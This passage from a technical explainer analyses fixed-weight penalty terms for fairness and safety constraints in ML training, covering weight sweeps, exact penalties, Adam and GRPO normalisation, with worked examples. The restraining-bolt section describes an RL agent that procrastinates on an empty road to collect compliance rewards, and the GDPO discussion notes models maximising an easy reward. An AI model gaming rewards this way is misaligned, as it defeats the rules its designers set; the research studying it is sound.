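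The range of weights tried in published experiments varies widely between fairness terms. Liu and colleagues compared their Cauchy-Schwarz term, which measures how far apart two groups' distributions of predictions are, with several older terms. They tried weights from 0.5 to 4 on the difference in mean predictions, from 0.05 to 1 on mutual information, from 0.1 to 1,000 on the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (another measure of statistical dependence), and from 0.000001 to 150 on their own term. A weight of 1 is at the top of one of these ranges and near the bottom of another, so a reader can't tell from the weight alone how seriously a developer took fairness.

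Ramirez and colleagues add that a weight that works for one task or architecture may fail on another, because the right value depends on the shape and scale of both functions. With several constraints, the developer must also choose the weights jointly.

This is awkward if the weights are supposed to express people's values. Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025), in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, define eight measures of fairness and let stakeholders negotiate a weight for each. The measures differ in whether they compare individuals or groups, whether they accept existing differences in merit as legitimate, and whether they cover everyone or only people who truly qualify. All eight are ratios in which 1 means parity, which makes their weights easier to compare than if one measure were a ratio and another a covariance. Equal weights still don't produce equal improvements, because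 one measure may be easier to improve than another, and a stakeholder can't tell which from the weights.

### What sweeps over the weight have found

How much predictive performance a model loses when it is made fairer varies greatly between datasets. De Vos, Van Belle and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-Centric Fairness*, trained classifiers that rank people for a limited resource, such as a special offer to customers who seem about to leave. They penalised the distance between two groups' distributions of scores. Their two weights add up to one, and they tried 20 values for the fairness weight, from 0 to 0.95. In the notation used here, λ ran from 0 to 19, with more than half of the values at or below 1.

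On two customer datasets, with about 7,000 and 45,000 people, fairness improved substantially with a minor loss of predictive performance. On Adult, a census dataset used to predict who has a high income, even a small increase in the weight reduced performance. De Vos and colleagues also found some penalised models that were both fairer and better at prediction than the unpenalised one. At exact minima, a larger weight never lowers the training loss L, but they measured performance on separate test data and suggest that the penalty sometimes worked as a regulariser.

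They also tested a narrower penalty that compares only the highest-scoring people in each group, because nobody else would get the resource anyway. It gave a better trade-off than the penalty on all scores, especially when the training data were heavily biased. The choice of constraint term therefore determines which trade-off curve the weight moves a model along. A third version, which compared only the scores above a fixed cut-off, was unstable in early trials. Even with very small weights, every score ended up below the cut-off. When that happens, the term has nothing to compare, so a model can satisfy it by selecting no one.

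Liu and colleagues tuned the weight on their term for each dataset and averaged the results over ten splits of the data. The table gives the results with gender as the protected attribute. The gap is the difference in percentage points between the rates of positive predictions for men and women.

| Task | Accuracy without term | Accuracy with term | Gap without term | Gap with term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
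| High income (Adult) | 85.6% | 83.3% | 16.5 | 2.4 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 66.9% | 64.3% | 13.2 | 1.3 |
| High income (American Community Survey) | 82.0% | 81.9% | 10.3 | 0.8 |
| "Attractive" face (CelebA) | 78.1% | 65.1% | 51.7 | 1.0 |

Removing most of the gap barely lowered accuracy on the American Community Survey data but lowered it by 13 points on the face data, where always guessing the more common label would score about 51%. The face data had by far the largest gap without the penalty, so a large part of what the unpenalised model had learned about the label was probably tied to gender.

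A weight also controls only the measure it multiplies. On the Adult dataset, a penalty on the difference in mean predictions reduced that difference from 16.5 points to 1.3, but the gap in true positive rates (the share of high earners the model correctly identifies) rose from 8.4 points to 20.2.

In one of Liu and colleagues' sweeps, a larger weight made fairness worse. On Adult, raising the weight on the Cauchy-Schwarz term from 0.01 to 0.05 reduced the gap from 6.7 points to 2.8, the best fairness of the values they plotted. At 0.1 fairness was significantly worse again, so a developer who assumed that more weight meant more fairness would have chosen the worse model. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the gap on test data isn't the term that training minimised. Training may also have stopped further from the minimum at the larger weight.

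*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) reports another reversal, in a simulated lender. The lender learns whether applicants repay only if it approves them, so a second model predicts whether rejected applicants would have repaid. One term in the loss keeps those predictions reliable by discouraging the lender from rejecting kinds of people it has rarely accepted. The paper tested five weights on this term, from 0 to 0.2, with 25 runs of each. The true disparity between the groups was lowest at 0.1 and highest at 0.2.

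They explain that the largest weight can lead the lender to approve too many people. The fairness measure in this test was the share of correct decisions in each group, and a lender that approves nearly everyone makes more mistakes in the group that is less likely to repay. The weight multiplied a measure of reliability, and raising the weight improved fairness only up to a point.

### A target that no weight reaches

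Some sweeps go from missing the target at one weight to overshooting it at the next. Ramirez and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 400 points and required its average predicted probability for one class to be at least 70%. They tried 20 weights from 0 to 100. At a weight of 1, the average was 54% and accuracy was 99.5%. At the next weight, 2.15, the average was 75% and accuracy had fallen to 74%. When they let training adjust the weight as a multiplier, it settled at 1.83, with an average of 70% and an accuracy of 84%. A multiplier of 1.83 means that relaxing the requirement by one percentage point would reduce the task loss by about 0.018. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer sweep may well find a fixed weight that works.

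For other problems, no weight reaches the target, however fine the sweep. Ramirez and colleagues adapt an example from Degrave and Korshunova in which the task loss is L = cos x and the constraint term is C = sin x, for x from 0 to π/2. As x increases, L falls from 1 to 0 and C rises from 0 to 1. The best feasible x is therefore the largest one that satisfies C ≤ ε, which is x = arcsin ε. If ε = 0.6, x is about 0.64 and the task loss is 0.8.

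The weighted sum to minimise is cos x + λ sin x. Its second derivative, −cos x − λ sin x, is negative inside the range, so its graph is an arch and its lowest point is at one of the ends. The sum is 1 at x = 0 and λ at x = π/2.

| Weight λ | Minimiser x | Task loss L | Constraint term C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | π/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Exactly 1 | 0 or π/2 | 1 or 0 | 0 or 1 |
| Above 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
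| No weight | 0.64 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Training ignores the requirement at any weight below 1, and at any weight above 1 it drives C to zero at the highest possible task loss. The best feasible point still has an exchange rate. Since L*(ε) = √(1 − ε²), the rate is ε/√(1 − ε²), or 0.75 when ε = 0.6. But with λ = 0.75, the weighted sum at that point is 1.25, its maximum along the trade-off curve. The gradient is zero there, but after any small perturbation gradient descent moves away toward one end of the curve.

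In the quadratic example, each further relaxation of the requirement reduces the training loss by less than the one before, so for a given weight there is a point past which relaxing further no longer lowers the weighted total. In the cosine example, each further relaxation reduces the loss by more. If the first step lowers the total, so does every later one, and the minimum moves to the end of the range.

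The same thing can happen with ordinary models. Suppose a lender can choose among three models. Model A makes errors on 10% of applicants and has a gap of 12 percentage points between two groups. Model B makes errors on 14% and has a gap of 5 points, and model C makes errors on 15% and has no gap. If the requirement allows a gap of up to 5 points, B has the fewest errors of the models that meet it. When the loss is the error rate plus λ times the gap, B beats A only if 14 + 5λ < 10 + 12λ, so λ must be above 0.57. B beats C only if 14 + 5λ < 15, so λ must be below 0.2. No weight satisfies both conditions.

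On a graph with C on one axis and L on the other, points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weight. Minimising the sum means sliding this line down until it only just touches the trade-off curve. If the curve is convex, bowing towards the origin, every point on it minimises the sum for some weight. If part of the curve bulges away from the origin, the line stops at points on either side of the bulge, and no weight reaches the points between them. In the cosine example, the whole curve is a quarter-circle that bulges away from the origin, so the line can stop only at its two ends.

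It is hard to tell how often this happens in practice. Neural networks have non-convex losses, but a non-convex loss can still have a convex trade-off curve. Ramirez and colleagues point out that checking the curve near the constraint level would require solving the constrained problem first. A plot of a sweep is also weak evidence, because at exact minima a sweep finds only points that the sliding line can touch. Those points look convex whether or not the true curve has a bulge. A bulge would appear only as a gap between points that doesn't close as the sweep gets finer.

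If the requirement applies to an average, a developer can sometimes get around a bulge by mixing two models. In the cosine example, choosing x = π/2 with probability 0.6 and x = 0 otherwise gives an average C of 0.6 and an average task loss of 0.4, half that of the best single model. But 60% of the time, the chosen model breaks the requirement. That might be acceptable for an average approval rate, but not for a rule that every deployed model has to meet.

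The cosine example also shows how random starting points can break the monotonicity result. Gradient descent moves towards 0 if tan x is below λ and towards π/2 if it is above. A run with λ = 0.7 that starts at x = 0.5 therefore ends at 0, with C = 0, while a run with λ = 0.9 that starts at x = 1 ends at π/2, with C = 1. The larger weight produces the worse result because the λ = 0.7 run stopped at a local minimum.

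### Penalising only the violation

To avoid overshooting the level, a developer can penalise only the excess:

L + λ max(0, C − ε)

In the quadratic example with ε = 1, this makes the weight much easier to choose. When θ is below 1, the penalty is zero and the task gradient pushes θ up. When θ is above 1, the slope of the loss is 2(θ − 3) + 2λθ, which increases with θ and approaches 2(λ − 2) as θ falls to 1. If λ is at least 2, the slope is therefore positive everywhere above 1, and the minimum is exactly at θ = 1. This kind of penalty is called exact in optimisation theory.

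With the squared violation, λ max(0, C − ε)², C ends slightly above ε at any finite weight, as with the gene-network penalty described earlier. The penalty's slope shrinks to zero as C approaches ε, but the task gradient doesn't, so the penalty is too weak to offset it near the limit. The table shows the value of C at the minimum for each kind of term.

| Weight λ | Weighted sum, λC | Violation, λ max(0, C − 1) | Squared violation, λ max(0, C − 1)² |
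|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1.66 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.39 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 1 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 0.0009 | 1 | 1.01 |

The threshold of 2 is the exchange rate λ*. Below it, breaking the requirement saves more task loss than the penalty costs. The same holds whenever the ordinary weighted sum with weight λ* has its minimum at the best feasible model, as it does in the convex case. For any λ of at least λ*,

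L + λ max(0, C − ε) ≥ L + λ*(C − ε) ≥ L*(ε)

The best feasible model has no violation, so its penalized loss is exactly L*(ε), and no other model has a lower one. The developer still doesn't know λ*, but now only needs a weight above it. In the quadratic example, a weight of 10 leaves the task loss at 4, whereas the same weight in the ordinary weighted sum raises it to about 7.4. This exactness requires a kink at C = ε, where the gradient jumps, and gradient descent with a fixed step size tends to oscillate across it.

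With the squared violation, the leftover breach v is predictable. The slope of λv² is 2λv, so at the minimum the term acts like an ordinary weight of 2λv. That has to equal the exchange rate at the level reached, which gives

v = (exchange rate)/(2λ)

Multiplying the weight by ten therefore divides the breach by roughly ten. A developer can also compensate by training with a stricter level than the real one. In the example, setting the level to 0.9 with λ = 10 puts the minimum exactly at C = 1. Choosing the right margin requires an estimate of the exchange rate or a few trial runs.

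An exact penalty can also reach some targets that no weighted sum can. In the cosine example with ε = 0.6, the penalized loss falls to 0.8 at the best feasible point, then follows an arch that ends at 0.4λ when x = π/2. For any weight above 2, the far end is higher than 0.8, so the best feasible point is the global minimum. If the weight is above the exchange rate of 0.75 but below 2, that point is only a local minimum, because ignoring the requirement altogether gives a lower penalized loss.

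Gradient descent may miss the right answer even when that answer is the global minimum. With λ = 3, a run that starts at x = 1.3 moves to the endpoint π/2 and stays there, because sin x is almost flat near π/2 and its gradient is too weak to overcome the task gradient.

Valdrighi and colleagues penalized constraint violations in their simulated lender. They wanted the true disparity between the groups to be at most 0.05, but capped the estimated disparity at 0.025 to allow for errors in the guesses about rejected applicants. They tried weights of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10. The estimated disparity fell from 0.30 at the lowest weight to 0.02 at the highest, and met the constraint only at 5 and 10. At 4 it was slightly too high, but the lender's average reward was better.

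This is roughly the pattern the theory predicts, with a threshold between 4 and 5. The threshold is less precise than in the quadratic example because reinforcement learning doesn't find exact minima.

### Rewarding compliance and punishing violations

Social norms raise a related problem because many apply only under certain conditions. For example, a car must stop at a crossing if there are pedestrians. In AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), Emery Neufeld and Agata Ciabattoni describe the restraining bolt, a method that gives a reinforcement-learning agent an extra reward whenever its behaviour satisfies a rule written in formal logic.

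In logic, "if there are pedestrians, the car stops" is also true when there are no pedestrians. The agent therefore collects the reward on an empty road, and may learn to prolong its journey to collect more. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Radu Florin Tulcan showed in 2024 that in some scenarios the agent either ignores the norm or procrastinates in this way, whatever rewards the designer chooses.

This can happen in an invented example where a car approaches a crossing with a pedestrian on it. The car has three options, and it earns a bonus b for every step in which the logical rule is true.

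| Behaviour | Task reward | Steps that earn the bonus | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive through | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Stop, then drive on | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Turn off and wait on an empty road | 0 | 20 | 0 |

Stopping beats driving through only if 8 + 2b > 10, so b must be above 1. It beats waiting on the empty road only if 8 + 2b > 20b, so b must be below about 0.44. No value of b meets both conditions, so no bonus makes stopping the best choice. As with the lender's three models, when task reward is plotted against bonus steps, stopping lies below the straight line between the other two options.

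Neufeld and colleagues responded with the normative restraining bolt, which punishes violations instead of rewarding compliance. It comes from a tradition in the logic of obligation that treats a duty as a rule whose violation brings a sanction. In the example, with a penalty p, driving through earns 10 − p, stopping earns 8 and waiting earns 0, so any penalty above 2 makes stopping best. As with the exact penalty, the designer only needs to choose a large enough number. The improvement comes from changing what the term counts, so that the agent no longer earns anything for an empty road.

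Punishments can also handle rules about what to do after breaking another rule. In the AIhub article's example, a driver must keep 10 metres from the cars in front and behind. If the car behind gets too close, the driver must slow down to leave more room ahead. Each rule can have its own punishment, so an agent that has broken one still has a reason to obey the other.

Designers still had to find the penalties by trial and error, which was especially difficult when norms conflicted. They also had to retrain the agent whenever a norm changed, and had no guarantee that the best policy under the chosen penalties would minimize violations.

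The 2025 IJCAI paper behind the AIhub article introduces a version in which the designer ranks the norms and an algorithm from multi-objective reinforcement learning calculates how large each penalty has to be. Suppose that breaking a high-ranked norm once would let an agent avoid three violations of a lower-ranked one, each with a penalty of 5, and earn 10 in task reward. The penalty for breaking the high-ranked norm would then have to be more than 25. The designer can also switch individual norms on and off.

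Neufeld and colleagues tested the method in a simple grid world where an agent collects resources. In one test, the agent had to stay out of dangerous areas and reach a market by a deadline, with the deadline ranked higher. It entered a dangerous area once, because it would otherwise have been stuck at the start. Later it avoided another such area, although going through would have let it collect more resources. The researchers prove that an agent will violate the norms as little as possible, in order of rank, provided that it learns optimal behaviour, which is easier in a small grid world than on a road.

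## Does training still converge?

Neufeld and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the agent learns optimal behaviour, and the proof that a larger weight never raises C assumes that training finds the exact minimum. For a neural network, theory guarantees only that gradient descent, with a fixed weight and small enough steps, approaches a point where the gradient of L + λC is zero. That point may violate the requirement. The weight also affects how small the steps have to be and how noisy they are. With some common optimisers, a large weight can leave the main task with almost no influence on each step.

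### What theory guarantees

Write F for the weighted sum L + λC. Suppose F is smooth, which here means that its gradient changes by at most K times the distance moved. A gradient step with a learning rate of 1/K then lowers F by at least

‖∇F‖²/(2K)

If F has a lower limit, it can't keep falling by a fixed amount forever, so the gradient must shrink towards zero. The model approaches a stationary point, where ∇L + λ∇C = 0. In a neural network, this may be a local minimum or a flat region, and a much better model may exist elsewhere.

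In practice, training estimates the gradient from random batches. A similar guarantee holds if the estimates are right on average, their variance is bounded, and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, for example in proportion to 1/t at step t. With a constant learning rate, the parameters keep fluctuating around the stationary point.

This argument does not depend on the constraint level ε. In the one-parameter example with λ = 1, training converges to θ = 1.5, where C is 2.25. If the requirement is C ≤ 1, the converged model violates it and further training will not help, so a level loss curve is not evidence that the model meets the constraint.

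The argument also fails for a penalty with a kink, such as λ max(0, C − 1). In the same example, with λ = 10 and a learning rate of 0.01, one step takes θ from just above 1 to about 0.85. Four smaller steps bring it back to about 1.02, and the cycle repeats. A smaller learning rate makes θ swing over a smaller range.

### How the weight limits the learning rate

For the ordinary weighted sum in that example, the minimum is at 3/(1 + λ), and each step multiplies the distance to it by

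1 − 2η(1 + λ)

The distance shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so training is stable only if η < 1/(1 + λ). The table shows the results for the learning rate of 0.1 used earlier.

| Weight λ | Factor per step | Behaviour from θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | approaches the minimum steadily |
| 4 | 0 | reaches the minimum in one step |
| 8 | −0.8 | overshoots each time, but converges |
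| 9 | −1 | jumps between 3 and −2.4 forever |
| 10 | −1.2 | moves further away at every step |

The same limit applies more generally. If the gradient of L changes by at most K_L per unit of distance and the gradient of C by at most K_C, then the gradient of the sum changes by at most K_L + λK_C, and gradient descent is stable for

η < 2/(K_L + λK_C)

For large weights, doubling λ roughly halves this limit on the learning rate. A developer who tries many weights with a single learning rate may therefore see the runs with the largest weights fail and conclude that the constraint harms performance too much, when the learning rate was too high for those weights.

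Shorter steps fix the instability but can slow down the rest of the learning. Suppose a second parameter affects only the task:

L = (θ₁ − 3)² + (θ₂ − 3)²  and  C = θ₁²

With λ = 1, a learning rate of 0.25 takes θ₁ to its best value in one step and halves the error in θ₂ at every step. The error in θ₂ falls below 1% of its initial size in seven steps. With λ = 99, training converges only if the learning rate is below 0.01. At 0.005, θ₁ still needs one step, but the error in θ₂ shrinks by only 1% per step and takes about 460 steps to fall below the same threshold. A large λ therefore makes θ₂ learn far more slowly, even though the constraint doesn't involve θ₂. Such a problem is called ill-conditioned, because the loss curves much more sharply in some directions than in others.

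Making the weights add up to one avoids the divergence. In the one-parameter example, this divides the whole gradient by 1 + λ, which leaves the minimum in place and makes any learning rate below 1 stable, whatever the weight. But the task gradient shrinks as the constraint's weight rises, so θ₂ in the other example still converges slowly.

The choice of notation can therefore change the results of a sweep. *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning* (2026) studies models that train on a main task and a weighted second task. When the two tasks are perfectly correlated, the effective learning rate is the nominal rate times the sum of the two weights, so raising the second weight while the main task's weight stays at 1 has the same effect as raising the learning rate. This effect disappears if the weights sum to one, but a larger second weight then slows learning on the main task when the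 tasks are less correlated. In both cases, a sweep over the weight also partly varies the learning rate.

### Noise from small batches

The convergence guarantee for training on random batches requires gradient estimates that are right on average. An ordinary task loss meets this condition because it is an average over individuals. A gap between groups depends on everyone in the batch together, and small batches can distort it badly.

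Suppose a lender approves half the applicants in each of two groups, so the true gap in approval rates is zero. With 16 people from each group in a batch, each group's approval rate has a standard deviation of 0.125, and the absolute gap averages about 0.14, so training would be correcting a gap that doesn't exist. If the true gap were five percentage points, the disadvantaged group would have the higher approval rate in roughly a third of batches, and the constraint gradient would then point in the wrong direction. The noise is smaller if the constraint uses predicted probabilities, which usually vary less than yes-or-no decisions. If they have a standard deviation of 0.2 within each group, the average spurious gap is about 0.06. The constraint's weight multiplies this noise along with the useful part of the gradient.

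Some of the errors cancel over many batches, but squaring the gap leaves a bias, as the earlier calculation for the lender showed. *Metrizing Fairness* (Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn, 2022) proves this for a large family of distances between two groups' predictions. The average batch estimate is never below the true value, and it is above the true value when the two groups' predictions have identical distributions, unless everyone receives the same prediction.

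They remove the bias for squared maximum mean discrepancy by leaving out comparisons of a person with themselves. Applied to the squared difference in means, the corrected estimate is

(m_A − m_B)² − s²_A/n_A − s²_B/n_B

where s² is the sample variance of the predictions in each group. For the four loan applicants, the uncorrected value was 0.09. The two corrections are 0.0225 and 0.0625, which leave 0.005. If those four people were a random batch from a larger population, almost all of the measured disparity could be noise. The corrected estimate can be negative in a single batch, but it is right on average.

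Each batch also needs at least two people from each group, so Rychener and colleagues let a batch grow until it contains them. They then correct the task loss for the bias that the varying batch size introduces. With suitable learning rates, gradient descent on these estimates converges in expectation to a stationary point of the task loss plus the weighted penalty.

The correction was tested on simulated data, using a small neural network and a weight of 2. With batches of four, the uncorrected method stopped improving after about 500 examples, at a relatively high test loss. With batches of 50, it was still improving after 4,000 examples, though it started more slowly because it had to wait for each batch to fill. The corrected method didn't need the larger batches. The experiment used the Adam optimiser, but the convergence guarantee is for plain stochastic gradient descent.

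*Dr. FERMI* (2023) also warns that simply running its fairness method on small batches doesn't converge. It adds auxiliary variables that turn the objective into an average over individuals. The squared gap gives a simple illustration of how this can work, because

(m_A − m_B)² = max over w of [2w(m_A − m_B) − w²]

For a fixed w, the expression in brackets contains no squared mean, so a batch can estimate it without bias. Training changes the model to lower the expression and changes w to raise it. Each step moves w part of the way towards the latest batch's gap, so w is a running average of the gaps. If w keeps 90% of its old value at each step, the average spurious gap in the example above falls from 0.14 to about 0.03. But w lags behind when the model changes quickly. *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization* (2021) claims to present the first batch-based fairness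 algorithm with guaranteed convergence.

Larger batches are the simplest remedy, but the noise falls only with the square root of batch size, so reducing the spurious gap from 0.14 to 0.014 takes about 1,600 people per group instead of 16. Small groups make this harder. If a group makes up 5% of the data, a random batch of 64 contains about three of its members on average, and nearly 4% of batches contain none.

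Stratified batches, which draw a set number of people from each group, avoid empty groups. They also prevent the error mentioned earlier, in which small gaps within batches add up to a larger overall gap. Suppose one batch has nine people from group A and one from group B, all with a prediction of 0.8, and another has one from A and nine from B, all with a prediction of 0.2. Neither batch has a gap, but the overall average is 0.74 for A and 0.26 for B. Troxell and colleagues bound this error using the largest difference between a batch's group share and the overall share. If the groups are the same size, every batch is within one percentage point of an equal split, and no group's average prediction exceeds 0.8, the overall gap can exceed the largest batch gap by at most about 0.03.

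### What Adam does to the weight

Adam is one of the most widely used optimisers for neural networks. For each parameter, it keeps a running average of the gradient, m, and a running average of the squared gradient, v. Apart from a correction early in training and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, its update is

θ ← θ − ηm/√v

If the gradient is steady, Adam's ratio m/√v is 1 or −1, so the parameter moves by the learning rate η per step however large the gradient is. *Unit Scaling* (2023) notes that multiplying a parameter's gradients by a constant doesn't affect Adam's path if ε, the tiny number added to the denominator, is zero.

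When the loss has two terms, m is the sum of a part from each term, but both parts share the same divisor, so a term's influence is no longer proportional to its own gradient. *Task-Contribution Dynamics of Adam in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Zheng and Song, 2026) uses this split to measure how much each term contributes to an update. The table shows an example for one parameter whose task gradient is always −2 and whose constraint gradient is always 1, with contributions in units of η.

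| Weight λ | Task, gradient descent | Constraint, gradient descent | Task, Adam | Constraint, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| 10 | +2 | −10 | +0.25 | −1.25 |
| 100 | +2 | −100 | +0.02 | −1.02 |

With gradient descent, a large constraint weight makes the step too long, and training may diverge. With Adam, the step stays the same length, but the task loss contributes almost nothing to it. Training is then stable, but the model barely learns the task. This failure is easier than divergence to mistake for a real trade-off between the task and the constraints.

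Rare violations can have a similar effect. Suppose the task gradient is 1 in every batch, while the constraint gradient is 1 in one batch out of 100 and zero in the rest. With λ = 100, the large gradients raise √v to about 10. Since v typically averages over roughly the last thousand batches, task updates are about ten times smaller even in batches without a violation.

Adam doesn't move the point where the two gradients cancel, because zero divided by √v is still zero. It does change the path and speed of training, which matter when training ends before reaching that point.

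*Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) shows that, under Adam, a task's weight cancels out for parameters that only that task uses, but not for shared ones. A parameter that affects only the constraint therefore gets updates of the same size whether the constraint's weight λ is 0.001 or 1.

A developer can instead apply the constraint gradient after Adam's rescaling. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) studies this for a penalty on the squared size of the parameters, whose gradient shrinks each parameter towards zero. Under gradient descent, adding the penalty to the loss is the same as shrinking every parameter by a fixed percentage at each step, if the developer adjusts the coefficient for the learning rate. Under Adam the two differ, because when the penalty is in the loss, Adam rescales its gradient too. If two parameters have the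 same value but typical gradients of 10 and 0.1, Adam then shrinks the one with the larger gradient about 100 times less.

AdamW, a variant of Adam, rescales only the task gradient and then shrinks all parameters at the same rate. In image classification, it reduced test error by about 15% compared with Adam with an L2 penalty in the loss. It also made the best penalty strength less dependent on the learning rate.

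For a social or safety constraint, the corresponding update is

θ ← θ − η(m_L/√v_L + λ∇C)

where m_L and v_L come from the task gradient alone. The task now keeps its full step, but a large λ can again cause divergence. The resting point moves too. It is now where ∇L + λ√v_L∇C = 0, so the effective weight differs from one parameter to another, and the result generally doesn't minimise L + λC for any single λ. Loshchilov and Hutter's results concern a penalty whose purpose is to improve prediction, so they don't establish that this update would make a model fairer or safer.

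Other methods keep separate averages for each term. As Zheng and Song describe it, AdaTask runs Adam on each term and adds the updates, while MultiAdam averages them. *MTAdam* (2020) also keeps separate averages, but divides by the largest v among the terms. If a developer runs Adam separately on L and λC, the weight λ cancels out. Applying the weight after the rescaling restores its effect, but it then scales the constraint's update instead of its gradient. In the one-parameter example with steady gradients, the task would push θ up at speed η and the constraint would push it down at speed λη, so θ would go to about 3 for any weight below 1 and about 0 for any weight above 1, instead of settling at a compromise in between.

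Zheng and Song propose another variant with separate averages, which gave more accurate solutions than AdaTask on four physics problems. Their networks learn to satisfy an equation inside a region and conditions at its edge. The correct solution satisfies both, so better balance mainly helps training reach it. When a constraint conflicts with the task, changing the balance can also change which solution training reaches.

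### Rewards normalised within a group

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that scores each answer relative to others sampled for the same prompt, has a similar problem. It takes each answer's score, subtracts the group's average, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is called the advantage, and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. The score is usually r − λc, where r is the reward and c is the cost.

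The table compares four answers with λ = 1, where the reward r is 1 for a helpful answer and the cost c is 1 for a harmful one. The last column shows an alternative that normalises the reward and the cost separately before combining them.

| Answer | Reward r | Cost c | r − c | Advantage, combined first | Advantage, normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful but harmful | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.73 |
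| Helpful and safe | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.73 | 1.58 |
| Unhelpful, safe | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.42 |
| Unhelpful, safe | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.42 |

Combining helpfulness and cost first preserves their relative weights within a group, but not across prompts. With λ = 1, one unit of harm cancels one unit of helpfulness, so the harmful answer gets the same advantage as the unhelpful ones. With λ = 0.01, its advantage rises to 0.99, and training encourages it. But if all four answers to another prompt are helpful and one is also harmful, only the cost varies, so λ cancels out. The harmful answer then gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others get 0.58, whether λ is 0.01 or 100.

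*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* derives the general rule. The effective weight on the normalised cost is

λσ_c/σ_S

where σ_c is the standard deviation of the cost in the group and σ_S is that of the combined score. For λ = 0.01, this is about 0.009 on the first prompt and 1 on the second.

The paper tests fixed weights in a grid where an agent must reach a goal while avoiding lava on 20% of the squares. When the method combined the rewards before normalising them, even a weight of 0.01 reduced visits to lava almost to the minimum, so larger weights had little further effect. This would be expected if many groups differed mainly in how much lava the agent touched. When the method normalised each reward before combining them, visits fell gradually as the weight rose, and the agent reached the goal more often.

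Normalising first also distorts the objective, because it divides the cost by σ_c. With λ = 1 and a group of 16 answers, half of them helpful, the cost has an effective weight of about 2.1 relative to the original reward if one answer is harmful, and 1 if half are. Penalising rare harms more heavily may be desirable, but it is a different objective from r − λc. The paper acknowledges that its method doesn't exactly preserve the original objective, but argues that it is a more stable way to train.

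Subtracting the average without dividing would preserve the objective. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) does this in its experiments. In one of its tests, with a bonus for diverse answers, dividing moved the policy on which training settles by up to 0.19. With only two answers per group, dividing keeps only which answer scored higher, so a slight difference in harm counts as much as a large one.

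The undivided version doesn't always train well, though. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. Across five runs, normalising each reward before combining them gave higher scores on both than standard GRPO. GRPO without the division matched the gain in correctness, but the model failed to converge on the format. They warn that weights may still fail to set priorities when one reward is much easier to earn, because the model tends to maximise the easy one whatever its weight. To prevent this, they grant the easy reward only when the harder one reaches a threshold.

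*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps the combined score and changes only the divisor. In the paper's example with three rewards, the one with the widest range accounts for 91% of the variance that GRPO divides by, so it largely determines how strongly every answer in the group counts. CorrGRPO replaces covariances with correlations, which don't depend on each reward's range. Across models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, this raised the average pass rate on four coding tests by 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points over GRPO.

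The strongest evidence that the order matters for safety comes from driving. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* trained a vision-language model with three billion parameters to plan routes. It compared fixed weights with weights adjusted during training to target 99% compliance with each of three rules: cause no collisions, stay in the drivable area, and drive in the right direction. The fixed weights put 80% of the total on staying in the drivable area, because the initial model often left it. The results below are for real driving scenes, and the overall score runs from 0 to 1.

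| Training | Stayed in drivable area | Caused no collision | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 78.9% | 95.3% | 0.651 |
| Fixed weights, combined first | 64.3% | 88.7% | 0.463 |
| Fixed weights, normalised first | 76.5% | 93.2% | 0.623 |
| Adjusted weights, combined first | 88.7% | 95.5% | 0.743 |
| Adjusted weights, normalised first | 92.8% | 95.7% | 0.774 |

With fixed weights and rewards combined before normalising, training made the model worse at the rule that carried most of the weight. Normalising the rewards before combining them prevented most of that decline, but the model still did slightly worse than before training. Adjusting the weights helped more than changing the order of normalisation, but even the best version was still well below 99% on the drivable area.

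The comparison also included Proximal Policy Optimization with adjusted weights, which trains a second network to predict rewards and costs instead of comparing answers within a group. It scored 0.737 on the real scenes. On harder synthetic scenes that start from a poor position, it scored 0.536, slightly higher than the best GRPO version's 0.516, but it required training the extra network.

On school mathematics problems, the same paper made correctness a constraint and rewarded short answers. With adjusted weights, correctness rose when normalising came first, from 64% to 71% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 73% to 89% for one with 7 billion. The larger model's answers also became about twice as long, so some of its gain may have come from cutting less of its reasoning.

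*SafeDojo* (2026) uses separate normalisation for a robot arm that must handle objects without hitting obstacles. On the benchmark's first level, it completed tasks without a collision 8.25 percentage points more often than the strongest alternative. SafeDojo also trains the arm in a learned video simulation and predicts contacts with a separate model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of normalisation.

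## What happens when the two gradients oppose each other?

Training with a fixed weight converges where the task gradient and the weighted constraint gradient are equal and opposite, so some conflict between them is normal. Before that point, the right weight may still improve both terms at once, even when the gradients conflict. Gradient surgery methods change the gradients whenever they conflict. Recent defences use these methods to keep language models safe during fine-tuning, with very good reported results, but those results don't show that a well-chosen fixed weight would do worse.

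### One step with two gradients

Suppose a model with two parameters has a task gradient of (3, 1) and a constraint gradient of (−2, 1). Their inner product is negative, 3 × (−2) + 1 × 1 = −5, so the gradients conflict. With weight λ on the constraint, the combined gradient is (3 − 2λ, 1 + λ). A small step with learning rate η changes each term by about −η times the inner product of that term's gradient with the combined gradient.

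| Weight λ | Combined gradient | Change in task loss L | Change in constraint term C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 1) | −10η | +5η |
| 1 | (1, 2) | −5η | 0 |
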